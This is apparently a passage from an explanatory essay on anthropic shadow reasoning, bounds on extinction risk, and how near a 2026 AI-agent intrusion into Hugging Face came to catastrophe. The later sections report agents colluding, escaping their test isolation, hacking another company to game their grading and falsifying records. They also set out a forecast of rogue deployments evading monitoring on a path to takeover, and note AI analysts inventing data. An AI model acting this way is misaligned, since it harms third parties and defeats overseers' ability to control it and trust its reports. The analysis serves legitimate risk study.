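If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, the survivors' estimate is 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. The true probability of an eruption is 1/2, which is 5.5 times as high. Ćirković and colleagues call this ratio the overconfidence parameter. It grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and they say historical estimates deserve "no confidence" for events that would certainly kill everyone.

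The arithmetic is correct. If someone could run the history of many planets with these values, the few that still had life would have had an eruption in about one period in eleven.

### Why survivors should not multiply by 5.5

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The calculation predicts the record from a known P, whereas a geologist knows the record and wants to estimate P. That estimate requires Bayes' rule, and the evidence then includes our survival.

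In this example, the record covers eleven periods with one eruption, which life survived. P is either 1/2 or 1/11, and Q is still 0.1. The table splits the evidence into two parts.

| Evidence | Probability if P = 1/2 | Probability if P = 1/11 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for P = 1/11 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for P = 1/2 |
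| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for P = 1/11 |

The middle row shows the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Given that we survived, a single eruption in eleven periods favours the higher value of P. But survival was far more probable under the lower value, which outweighs this effect. The combined ratio of 72 to 1 is exactly the same as for a coin that landed heads once in eleven flips, where no catastrophe is involved.

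The two effects cancel in the same way whatever the numbers. The probability of k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal, is:

[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

The last factor, Q^k, is the chance that life survives all k eruptions. It does not contain P, so it scales the likelihood of every value of P equally and drops out of the comparison. The rest is the usual formula for the probability of k heads in n coin flips, which is highest when P equals k/n, the observed frequency. The peak narrows as the record gets longer. With a short record, a geologist with good independent reasons to expect a high P could still reasonably believe that P is high.

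Thomas sees the error as a form of base-rate neglect. People make the same kind of mistake when they consider only how well a medical test result fits a disease and forget how common the disease is. Our long survival should already make a high eruption rate improbable, before anyone counts the eruptions.

The cancellation also holds in the extreme case where every eruption is fatal. Survivors then necessarily find no eruptions, and Thomas thinks they should conclude that P is close to zero. The observed frequency of zero is probably a slight underestimate, as it would be for the chance of heads on a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row. Survivors can set an upper limit on the risk, just as an airline can after a decade without a collision.

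### The fishing net and the barking dog

The anthropic shadow may still seem intuitive despite the algebra, and Thomas traces this intuition to a misleading comparison. Sarah fishes in a pond with a net whose holes are six inches wide, and catches only fish longer than that. Her catch is no evidence about smaller fish, because the net could not have held them. Survivors likewise could not have found a fatal eruption in their past, so the absence of one seems to be no evidence about how likely such eruptions are.

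Now suppose Sarah knows that the maker designed the net to catch every fish in this pond. The large holes are then strong evidence that the pond has no small fish, although she still could not have caught one, because the size of the holes now depends on what is in the pond. In the volcano model, the existence of people after many periods also depends on the eruption rate, so their position is closer to Sarah's with this specially designed net. Similarly, in the centenarian example, if the investigator had picked ten people at random in their youth and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

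Thomas's other comparison involves no deaths. Jacob flips a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. His dog, Gemma, has a fixed chance of barking each time she sees heads, but she never barks. Her silence makes it more likely that there were few heads, but Jacob has counted the heads, so it gives him no further information about the coin. Heads represents an eruption, and a bark represents a fatal eruption.

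*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford 2022) had used a similar example, in which catastrophes sometimes turn the sky permanently green instead of killing anyone. People under a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate implies. They should still take their own record at face value, because a blue sky is also more likely when the rate is low.

### One's own existence as evidence

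Unlike Gemma's barking, a fatal eruption affects how many people exist. Thomas deals with this difference by imagining Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction. She studies the Earth and finds the same record as Jack, who lives there. Only Jill could have discovered a dead Earth, but they can share all their knowledge of the eruptions, and each can know that both of them exist. All Jack has left to learn is that he is Jack and not Jill. That is equally probable whatever the eruption rate, so it cannot be evidence about the rate. Jack should therefore trust the observed frequency if Jill should.

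A critic can still ask whether Jill should trust it. In her world too, the number of people who ever live depends on eruptions on Earth, and some theories of evidence make that number relevant. Suppose a man has forgotten who he is and thinks it equally likely that the world contains 10 people or 100. He then learns that he is Jacob. His chance of being Jacob was 1 in 10 in the small world and 1 in 100 in the large one, so he should now think the small world ten times as likely as the large one. If a coin flip decides how large the population will be, his credence in heads will also change when he learns his name. That credence can match the coin's known chance before or after he learns it, but generally not both.

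Thomas argues that people should match their credences to known chances in ordinary situations. He thinks it would be odd if reasoning about a coin flip depended on how many people might be born as a result. The principle is plausible but not proven, and Thomas expects it to be controversial.

But the conclusion does not depend on Thomas's principle alone. Philosophers have two main rules for such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if someone had first picked a possible world according to its prior probability and then picked them at random from the observers in it. Under the self-indication assumption, worlds with more observers also count as more probable to begin with. The rules often give different answers. For example, self-sampling leads to the doomsday argument, which self-indication cancels. That argument holds that humanity will probably end fairly soon,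 because people alive today would otherwise be improbably early in its history.

*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* (Taylor, 2023) tests both rules on a simplified Cold War. In half of all possible worlds, the high-risk ones, a cold war would cause extinction with 99% probability. In the other half, the probability is 10%. For people alive after a cold war, both rules give odds of 90 to 1 that their world is low-risk. Their credence in high risk therefore falls from 50% to about 1%, whereas an anthropic shadow would have left it at 50%. Taylor challenges defenders of the shadow to state a rule that produces it and to apply that rule to other cases.

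### The best defence of the shadow

One possible rule is that people should treat their own existence as certain, since they could never have observed the alternative. Jonas Moss defended a version of this rule in a comment on Crisford's post. He distinguished a bird's-eye view, which takes in every history, from a worm's-eye view, which takes in only histories that contain worms. An outsider who is shown only worlds with blue skies, because someone has discarded the rest, should correct for that selection. Moss thought survivors were in the same position.

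Crisford answered with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger, survives and has to play again with either gun. If survival were no evidence, the player would have no reason to prefer one gun to the other. But players who keep their gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while those who switch have about one in 1,000, because they are certain to use the dangerous gun once. Moss came to think it was incoherent to treat existence as certain when learning but not when acting, and withdrew the defence.

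Thomas's paper reopened the debate. Rose (2024) found it persuasive in a forum post also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, but some readers, including Will Howard, did not. Howard imagined a game in which a player draws a ball from a jar each round, replaces it and loses if it is red. Any player who reaches the end has seen only green balls, so Howard argued that such players would always be overconfident about the next draw. He retracted the objection after simulating the game. If half the jars contain 1% red balls and half contain 20%, about 99% of the players who last twenty rounds have the safer jar, so their confidence is justified, although a few of them will be wrong.

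A better defence is that if the universe contains a vast number of planets with life, some will still have observers at any given stage of history, even if planets are very dangerous. Somebody was therefore bound to be in our position. A person who reasons as a random member of the group at that stage learns nothing about the danger from being in it. Earth's history is then like that of a person whom an investigator chose for having lived to 100. The top row of the table disappears, the middle row remains, and the factor of 5.5 applies in full.

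The blogger Scott Alexander argued for taking such reasoning seriously because most planets probably cannot support life, and nobody should infer otherwise from the Earth. A commenter named Trammell replied that even if a long safe history is weak evidence about planets in general, it is evidence about this planet, which is what people need to predict the Earth's future.

The defence also requires a comparison group made up only of observers at the same stage of history as oneself. Crisford points out that this group would have to include aliens and that nobody knows how to match their stages to ours. The same stage could mean 4.5 billion years after a planet forms, or 100,000 years after the first language. With a broader group, most of the effect vanishes. Lukas Finnveden worked through a case with two planets and two periods, in which the risk of extinction per period is either 1/2 or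 1/10, with a starting credence of 50% in each. With one planet, surviving the first period lowers the credence in the higher risk to 36%. With two planets and the self-sampling assumption, it falls to 39%, whereas a full shadow would keep it at 50%. Trammell attributes even the small difference between 36% and 39% to the doomsday argument.

Finnveden thinks the narrow group probably does produce a shadow, but calls that group a "wild" choice. Ćirković and colleagues never argued for using it. Alexander concluded that the shadow might be true, with about as much weirdness as other puzzles of this kind. That is much weaker than the original claim that ordinary statistics require the correction. Unless someone finds an independent reason to use the narrow group, geologists should use the observed frequency.

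### Bounds on natural extinction

If survival is evidence, the age of the human species limits how high the natural risk of extinction could be. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated this limit by assuming a constant annual extinction rate μ, so that the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long would have been about 10% at an annual risk of 1 in 87,000 and about one in a million at 1 in 14,000, so they regard a natural risk above 1 in 14,000 per year as almost impossible. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, a 10% chance of surviving until now corresponds to an annual risk of 1 in 870,000.

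Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the shadow could undermine these bounds. A species may need a long time to develop the language and science to study its past, in which case any species able to do so will find a long history behind it. In their first model, this ability arises by chance at a constant rate, and the bounds rise by less than a factor of two, however slow the process is on average. The rise is small because, if extinction were very frequent, the few species that became observers would have done so unusually fast and would find a short history.

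Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that the bounds fail only if becoming an observer takes a nearly fixed time. If that time were close to 200,000 years, every species of observers would have a history at least that long, whatever the extinction rate. They reject this model as implausible, partly because some African communities had art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread elsewhere. Thomas argues that the original bounds hold even in this model. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it as given that humans became observers, but surviving long enough to do so is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. Once all the evidence is included, the adjustment disappears.

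Other species provide a check that depends less on this dispute. A high estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or an annual risk of about 1 in 556,000. This is well below both ceilings for *Homo sapiens*, though somewhat above the 1 in 870,000 for the genus. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million. The eruption of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago is a possible near miss. Ćirković and colleagues mention the theory that it reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. If humans survived only by extraordinary luck, other species should have suffered too, but most great apes had no population collapse at the time. People in South Africa also seem to have thrived before and after the eruption.

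Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the anthropic shadow by using the date the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, they reasoned, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier, before a catastrophe reached their region. From estimates of when habitable planets form, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than about once in a billion years.

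Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that Tegmark and Bostrom's method works only for catastrophes that also prevent planets from forming. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not yet exist, so Earth's late formation is not evidence of how often asteroids strike. The objection has less force against vacuum decay, which would permanently ruin a region of space. But Thomas finds that estimating the risk of vacuum decay does not require Earth's formation date. Using the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang gives an average interval of at least 4.5 billion years at 95% confidence, compared with 2.5 billion by Tegmark and Bostrom's method.

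### Old safety and new dangers

All these bounds assume that the danger has stayed constant or declined, but a natural disease may spread further today because people travel by air. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for such a disease to pose an annual extinction risk of 1 in 1,000, modern conditions must have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by 870 on their most optimistic bound. This calculation doesn't apply to nuclear weapons or engineered organisms, which have no natural risk to multiply.

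Even without the anthropic shadow, a short survival record can rule out only high levels of risk. By the rule used for airlines, 200,000 years without extinction put the 95% upper limit on a constant annual risk at about 1 in 67,000. Eighty years put it at nearly 4%, and five years at 45%. For a technology that becomes more powerful every year, even the five-year figure may be too low, because the earlier years did not test the later system.

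The blog post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies the anthropic shadow to warnings about AI. It argues that the failure of past predictions of doom should not reassure us, because anyone still alive to check them is bound to find them wrong. On Thomas's analysis, the failures do count against those predictions, because a world in which doom was likely would probably have ended. But they are evidence about the dangers that were predicted, and a new technology may have little in common with those.

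Human activity can also make a long-standing hazard more dangerous. In *A pin and a balloon* (2022), Turchin and two anonymous co-authors suggest that the Earth's climate may have stayed habitable partly by luck and may be close to a tipping point that carbon emissions could trigger. They compare it to an aircraft full of holes that flies steadily but breaks up when it lands. Their claim that such fragility is likely is doubtful because it relies on the anthropic shadow. But even without an anthropic shadow, past survival is weaker evidence of safety when conditions change, just as hours of level flight are good evidence that the wings will hold in level flight but much weaker evidence that they will survive landing.

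## How near was the Hugging Face incident of 2026 to a catastrophe?

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents got out of a test at OpenAI and broke into another company's systems. An agent is an AI model that can write text and also act on a computer by itself. Humanity's long survival is poor evidence about a technology this new, so people who argue about AI risk have studied this event closely.

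OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents a series of cybersecurity problems. Roughly a third of the problems were accidentally impossible to solve, according to *'Warning shots' for AI*, a page by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit that has long ranked loss of control over AI as the world's most pressing problem. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them made contact with each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face. They were looking for information about how their work would be marked, so that they could get credit for problems they could not solve as intended.

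The attack peaked between July 11 and 13. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. Early on July 12 most of them stopped at the same time, for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. It announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers, and it said so publicly the next day.

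The attack was plainly an incident, and it has also become a warning shot. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar cited the attack when they announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Whether it was a near miss depends on which catastrophe is meant. 80,000 Hours accepts that Hugging Face and its customers suffered no major damage, but argues that the harm might have been far greater if the agents had chosen a more important target with weaker security. That is plausible, although the agents would have needed a reason to attack such a target. They had a reason to attack Hugging Face, and they also got into a few accounts at other services that were useful to them. A hospital could have been attacked too if its systems had been useful to them. An AI takeover, which would be an existential catastrophe, is much further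 from what happened.

### Cotra's "more than 50% of the way"

However, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in a personal capacity at the end of August that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the AI cheating that was publicly known six months earlier.

The earlier cases were mostly examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by a method its developers did not intend. Typically a single agent altered a test or opened a file of answers. In the July incident, Cotra found hundreds of agents working together for days on projects that outlasted any one agent's run. She had expected a handful of separate escapes. Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others, and some tried to falsify the record of what they had done. She therefore compares the incident with the earlier cases by the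 number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-term their unwanted goals were, and how much they deceived.

Cotra argued that another jump of this size could motivate agents to try very hard to maintain a rogue deployment, a group of agents that keeps running secretly inside an AI company and outside its control. She thought the most advanced agents would probably be able to establish one within six months, by about the end of February 2027.

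Readers asked what would happen between that and a takeover. One listed possible mechanisms, including a biological weapon, a sudden coup by robots and superhuman persuasion, and objected that most would not be available within six months. On August 30 Cotra explained more fully that the rogue agents could recruit later, more capable models and weaken the company's security and monitoring. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, the agents could come to control the company and the development of its future models. By then governments and armed forces might depend on those models, and the agents could seize power by force. Another reader pointed out that the six-month date applies only to the first step. The reader who had listed mechanisms then supposed that the force would be nuclear, which Cotra had not specified in the explanation.

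The clarification makes the forecast more modest but the 50% harder to interpret. If one jump led from ordinary reward hacking to the July incident, and a second would lead to a rogue deployment, then the incident was halfway to a rogue deployment. It was halfway to a takeover only if the remaining steps would almost certainly follow. If there are four such steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, a rogue deployment leads to takeover 66% of the time, but if each has an even chance, it does so only 6% of the time.

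The main question is whether a rogue deployment would grow or be found. Cotra's argument for growth is that people would keep supplying it with computing power and better models without knowing it was there. She also notes that the July agents were trying to fool an automatic marking system, not human investigators, and thinks they could easily have been much stealthier. But a group that expands has more chances to be detected. An alarm at OpenAI went off on July 19, after agents in a separate test found keys left by the first group and used them to enter OpenAI's own systems. The alarm was late, but it led to the discovery of the whole incident.

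### The scale and what would count against it

Cotra gave no units, and the answer depends heavily on the scale. The table below shows several. The end points of a million and a billion cooperating agents are arbitrary, since nobody knows how many a takeover would need.

| What the scale measures | Position in July 2026 | End point | Share of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating agents | 1,200 | 1 million | 0.1% |
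| Cooperating agents, counted in powers of ten | 1,200 | 1 million | 51% |
| Cooperating agents, counted in powers of ten | 1,200 | 1 billion | 34% |
| Steps from rogue deployment to takeover, about seven in one reader's version | Part of the first | All seven | Under 15% |
| Jumps in behaviour, if a second leads straight to takeover | One | Two | 50% |

A scale in powers of ten makes sense if the number of agents grows by a constant factor each year, and AI systems have often improved in roughly that way. But a takeover also depends on human defences, which may not weaken at the same rate.

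Cotra's 50% describes how far AI behaviour had moved along a path and how fast it was moving. None of these figures is a probability, and they don't measure nearness as air safety investigators do, because Cotra did not claim that only chance prevented a takeover in July. By the definition used for the nuclear cases, the incident was not a near miss of a takeover, because far more than a few things would have had to go differently, but it could still be an early stage of a process that ends in one.

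The six-month forecast is easier to test than the 50% figure. Waiting for reports would be a weak test, because agents might be capable of a rogue deployment and never attempt one, or might succeed and stay hidden. If a successful deployment had an 80% chance of staying secret until the end of February, the absence of any report would be only 1.25 times as likely without a deployment as with one. In a better test, outside researchers would ask the best available agents to establish themselves in a copy of a company's network with its usual monitoring switched on. If the agents failed repeatedly despite a serious effort to get their best performance, the forecast would be wrong.

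The most relevant evidence on the 50% figure would be how later models behave in similar tests. If more capable models cooperated less in unauthorised ways, or gave up sooner on impossible tasks, the July incident would look like the result of a flaw in a particular training process rather than part of a trend. OpenAI's own inquiry provides some evidence of a trend, at least within that process. Forlini reports that the inquiry found unintended communication between agents "rose sharply over the course of training".

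### Powerful models or an open door

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, the law professor Kate Klonick objects to describing the incident as a story about the power of AI. She argues that OpenAI switched off its own safeguards, set up its test environment badly and exposed another company to harm. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". OpenAI's announcement emphasised how capable and persistent the models were, which made an apology sound like an advertisement. Klonick borrows the term "criti-hype" from the historian Lee Vinsel for warnings based on an industry's grandest claims about itself.

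Klonick is concerned about the remedies that follow. The day after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress introduced a bill requiring large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. She thinks a kill switch addresses the problem of an overly powerful machine, but the incident revealed a company that nobody was supervising. She would prefer independent audits of test environments, mandatory reporting and liability for harm to third parties. She does not suggest that OpenAI staged the attack. That theory is hard to reconcile with the harm to the company, whose largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August.

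The criticism of OpenAI's controls has held up well. The company took a week to learn of the breach and has conceded that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. But Klonick was writing four weeks before METR published its findings, and weak controls do not explain why hundreds of agents organised themselves to exploit them. Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI trains its agents to communicate with one another. Another part is that some of the problems were impossible. In Forlini's account of OpenAI's report, 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from the hardest 22%, so a hard task was about 47 times as likely to come up as an easier one. This fits a suggestion by one of Cotra's readers that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description, and that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their task. That is only partly reassuring, because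 Cotra worries about what agents will do when they try very hard.

Helen Toner, who runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, was less surprised. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) describes it as an open secret that AI developers had long expected an incident like this and that the best scientists still do not know how to prevent one. If so, how strongly the incident counts as evidence of danger depends on how likely it would have been if the danger were small. Suppose it had a 90% chance of happening by now if AI agents are very hard to control, and a 30% chance if they are fairly easy to control. The likelihood ratio is 3, so someone who thought it 50% likely that agents are very hard to control should move to 75%. Klonick's argument raises the 30% figure, perhaps to 60%, because even fairly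 controllable agents could easily cause such an incident if companies often leave their systems poorly secured. The same person should then move only from 50% to 60%.

Toner and Klonick emphasize different things, but both want outside oversight of what AI companies do with unreleased models, and neither proposal depends on Cotra's estimate being right.

The economist Tyler Cowen took some comfort from the mild outcome, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, replied that light rain at the edge of a hurricane doesn't mean the hurricane will be mild. He argued that the incident showed AI agents will attack real companies, and that there is ample other evidence of how much harm hacking can do. His reply works well for hacking but less well for takeover, because people know from experience that hurricanes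 get worse towards the centre, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. The harmless ending is therefore weak evidence, in either direction, about the later stages.

### Gaps in the record

All of these readings rely on an incomplete record. The models were running with reduced safeguards, as is common when companies measure what a model can do. METR thinks OpenAI's usual filters against hacking would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it was not asked to check. If METR is right, the incident is weaker evidence about publicly sold models than about tests. The tests will continue, however, and Beth Barnes of METR praised OpenAI for running them on models that rarely refuse requests, since otherwise nobody would learn how dangerous the models could be.

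It is also unclear how OpenAI trained the unreleased research model that led the attack. In July, Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, suspected that some of the models had received no alignment training, the stage meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. Astral Codex Ten noted that this was a guess. If it is correct, the incident does not show that such training fails. Shlegeris was not sure that the training would have prevented the attack either, and he warned people worried about AI not to overclaim and end up looking foolish. METR's report could have helped to settle how the model was trained, but OpenAI removed some of the details of its training and use, citing intellectual property.

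OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. A private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them to appear. METR states that, apart from removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

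The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and mostly studied the period from July 7 to 13. They estimate that they had slightly over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board, but some communication took place elsewhere. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though as far as METR could tell, they did this only in small experiments. METR found no case in which agents successfully altered their records after the fact, but could not rule it out.

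There were more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long or nearly so, and three people could not read them all in the time available. They gave most of the analysis to AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These assistants overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and produced over a thousand pages of analysis that was often hard to follow. METR warns that they may have described the agents' deception too charitably, which would make the incident look less alarming than it was, or exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, which would make it look more alarming. METR could not rule out that the assistants lied. Cotra bases her comparison partly on the agents' coordination and deception, so errors of this kind could distort her 50% figure.

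The public knows about the attack only because two companies chose to disclose it. Toner points out that no policy then aimed at the risks of advanced AI would have required them to tell even the government. Both companies also had an interest in how the story was told. Hugging Face promotes open AI models, which anyone can download, and its chief executive shared posts crediting one with a heroic defence. Astral Codex Ten objects that the attack had already succeeded and that the open model only helped to analyse the logs afterwards. A company's account of its own importance is weak evidence, because the company would probably say much the same if it were false. The basic facts of the intrusion are better supported, since the victim, the perpetrator and outside investigators agree on them.

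Later disclosures revealed incidents from before July. In September, researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June, using it to share answers and ways around restrictions. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had attacked the software service RubyGems two months before the Hugging Face incident. Cotra's comparison started from the cheating that was publicly known six months earlier. If unreported incidents filled the gap, the change was more gradual than it seemed. The total change would be the same, but a forecast that depends on another sudden jump would have less support.

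Several factual questions remain open:

- Why most of the agents stopped at the same moment on July 12. If a person or a safeguard stopped them, that is evidence of a working defence. If their allotted time happened to run out, it was luck.
- What exactly OpenAI told the agents to do. Forlini notes that the company's report omits the specific prompt.
- What happened when agents entered OpenAI's own systems between July 13 and 19. METR's inquiry did not cover this, and 80,000 Hours knows of no independent account.
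- Whether any agent copied OpenAI's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who had them could run the model beyond OpenAI's control, so the incident might not be over.

The last question is the most important for judging nearness, because if weights had escaped, OpenAI could no longer have ended the incident by switching off its own machines. In early September, forecasters answering *Will it be confirmed before 2027* on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 7% chance that the agents would be confirmed to have taken any weights. Only 14 people had contributed. The chance that a theft happened could also be higher, because it might not be confirmed in time. If forecasters thought that a real theft had a one in three chance of being confirmed by the end of the year, 7% would imply a 21% chance of theft.

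### The false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, the CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed a quite different event. An intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used AI to prepare the report. American forces made ready to intercept the ship. Officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned operation, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026).

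*What Actually Matters About AI Right Now* (Hayes, 2026) reports that an AI tool assessed the cargo, and that the analyst accepted its conclusion and then used an AI tool to turn the finding into a credible-looking report. American planes had taken off before the operation was called off. Hayes stresses that people believed a wrong assessment, and that the machine did not want anything or go rogue.

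The case resembles the false alarms of the Cold War more than it resembles the Hugging Face attack. As with the test tapes of 1962 and 1979, someone had to recognise the error in time. A war already under way nearby probably made the claim easier to believe, and the report's polish may have added to the problem. An officer who found both the conclusion and its presentation convincing still had only one piece of evidence.

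If CNN's sources are right, the ship was nearly boarded. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) attributes the larger claim, that the episode "almost started a war", to a single source. The consequences of a boarding would have depended largely on how the ship's crew and the Chinese government reacted. There is a partial precedent from 1993, when the United States wrongly accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapon ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none, and a diplomatic quarrel followed. A forced boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, but several steps would still have separated it from nuclear war. If a boarding had a 5% chance of leading to fighting, and fighting had a 5% chance of becoming nuclear, the chance of nuclear war would have been one in 400. These percentages are only guesses, but they show that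 an event that "almost" started a war could still have had a small chance of causing a nuclear one.

The report itself is also open to doubt. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. Retellings differ over who made the original mistake. In The Straits Times' summary an analyst misidentified the cargo, in Ruberry's an AI chatbot did, and in Hayes's the analyst trusted the chatbot. This matters because if the analyst would have made the same mistake without AI, the incident is evidence about military intelligence in general. Four sources are better than the single witness to the supposed launch order on Okinawa, but it would still be reasonable to count the ship incident as less than a full near miss.

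Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology world was too busy imagining doomsdays to notice a real danger between two nuclear powers. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, argues in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that claims of existential risk are overblown, and that company leaders market unreliable systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves. In 2021, Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors warned that people readily find meaning in fluent text that a language model has produced without any understanding. The ship report fits that warning closely.

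A system can be both unreliable and dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in a coordinated attack in July, then made elementary mistakes when METR used it to study the attack in August. Those mistakes don't show that the Hugging Face incident was hype. Judging how close the ship came to causing a war also requires different evidence from judging how close the agents came to a takeover. In the ship's case, the weapons and the rivalry between the two countries already existed, and the uncertainty is about what a few officials and commanders would have done. For a takeover, the uncertainty is also about whether AI systems will acquire abilities and aims that nobody has yet observed. The ship probably came closer to causing a war than the agents came to taking over OpenAI, let alone the world. But the military can require a second source before it acts on an AI-written report, while OpenAI and its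 competitors have not yet found a dependable way to stop their agents from cheating.

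## Counting AI incidents and estimating large failures from small ones

A single event such as the Hugging Face attack can be interpreted in many ways, so several organisations count AI incidents instead. The Loss of Control Observatory uses posts on X to count cases in which AI systems acted outside their users' control. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, runs the Observatory with funding from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The Observatory logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double June's total, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) put the total for the year so far at more than 1,600.

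*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a prototype that collected about 3.4 million posts between October 2025 and March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, used a word for deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. One AI model discarded 95% of them. A second model scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for how strongly they showed an AI system defying its user or hiding what it did. Posts that scored at least 5 described 698 separate incidents. In one, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its owner repeatedly told it to stop.

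The monthly count of incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3, so more complaints about AI alone would not easily explain the increase. But neither comparison accounts for growth in the use of agents, and AI companies released several new ones in those months. The count also depends heavily on the cut-off score of 5, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly that. Clearer screenshots alone could have moved many cases from 4 to 5.

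### The missing denominator

Three quantities determine how many reports arrive in a month:

reports = tasks given to AI × failures per task × share of failures that someone reports

The Observatory sees only the product. The table uses invented figures to show how differently a count could double from 160 to 320.

| Case | Agent tasks | Failures per 10,000 tasks | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
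| June | 10 million | 10 | 1.6% | 160 |
| July, if use doubled | 20 million | 10 | 1.6% | 320 |
| July, if reporting doubled | 10 million | 10 | 3.2% | 320 |
| July, if the failure rate doubled | 10 million | 20 | 1.6% | 320 |
| July, if use quadrupled and the failure rate halved | 40 million | 5 | 1.6% | 320 |

Judging whether the models are getting worse requires the number of tasks, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge their method cannot supply. The number of tasks matters less for estimating the total danger. If the conversion chance is fixed, the risk rises with the number of failures, even when failures increase only because people use the models more. Of the four versions of July, only the one in which reporting doubled is no more dangerous than June.

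All three quantities may well have risen. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that people had downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026. News of the Hugging Face attack broke in the second half of July and probably made users quicker to report odd behaviour. Nobody outside the AI companies can tell whether the failure rate also rose.

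Counts also depend on who is looking and on what they treat as one incident. The OECD's incident monitor gave the whole July surge a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the public AI Incident Database added 109 incidents between February and April 2026 and 148 in the next three months. Atherton explains that some of the first 109 were older events found through targeted searches, for example of Balkan news sources. The 36% increase may partly reflect more searching. Companies can find far more incidents than either project. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios story quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

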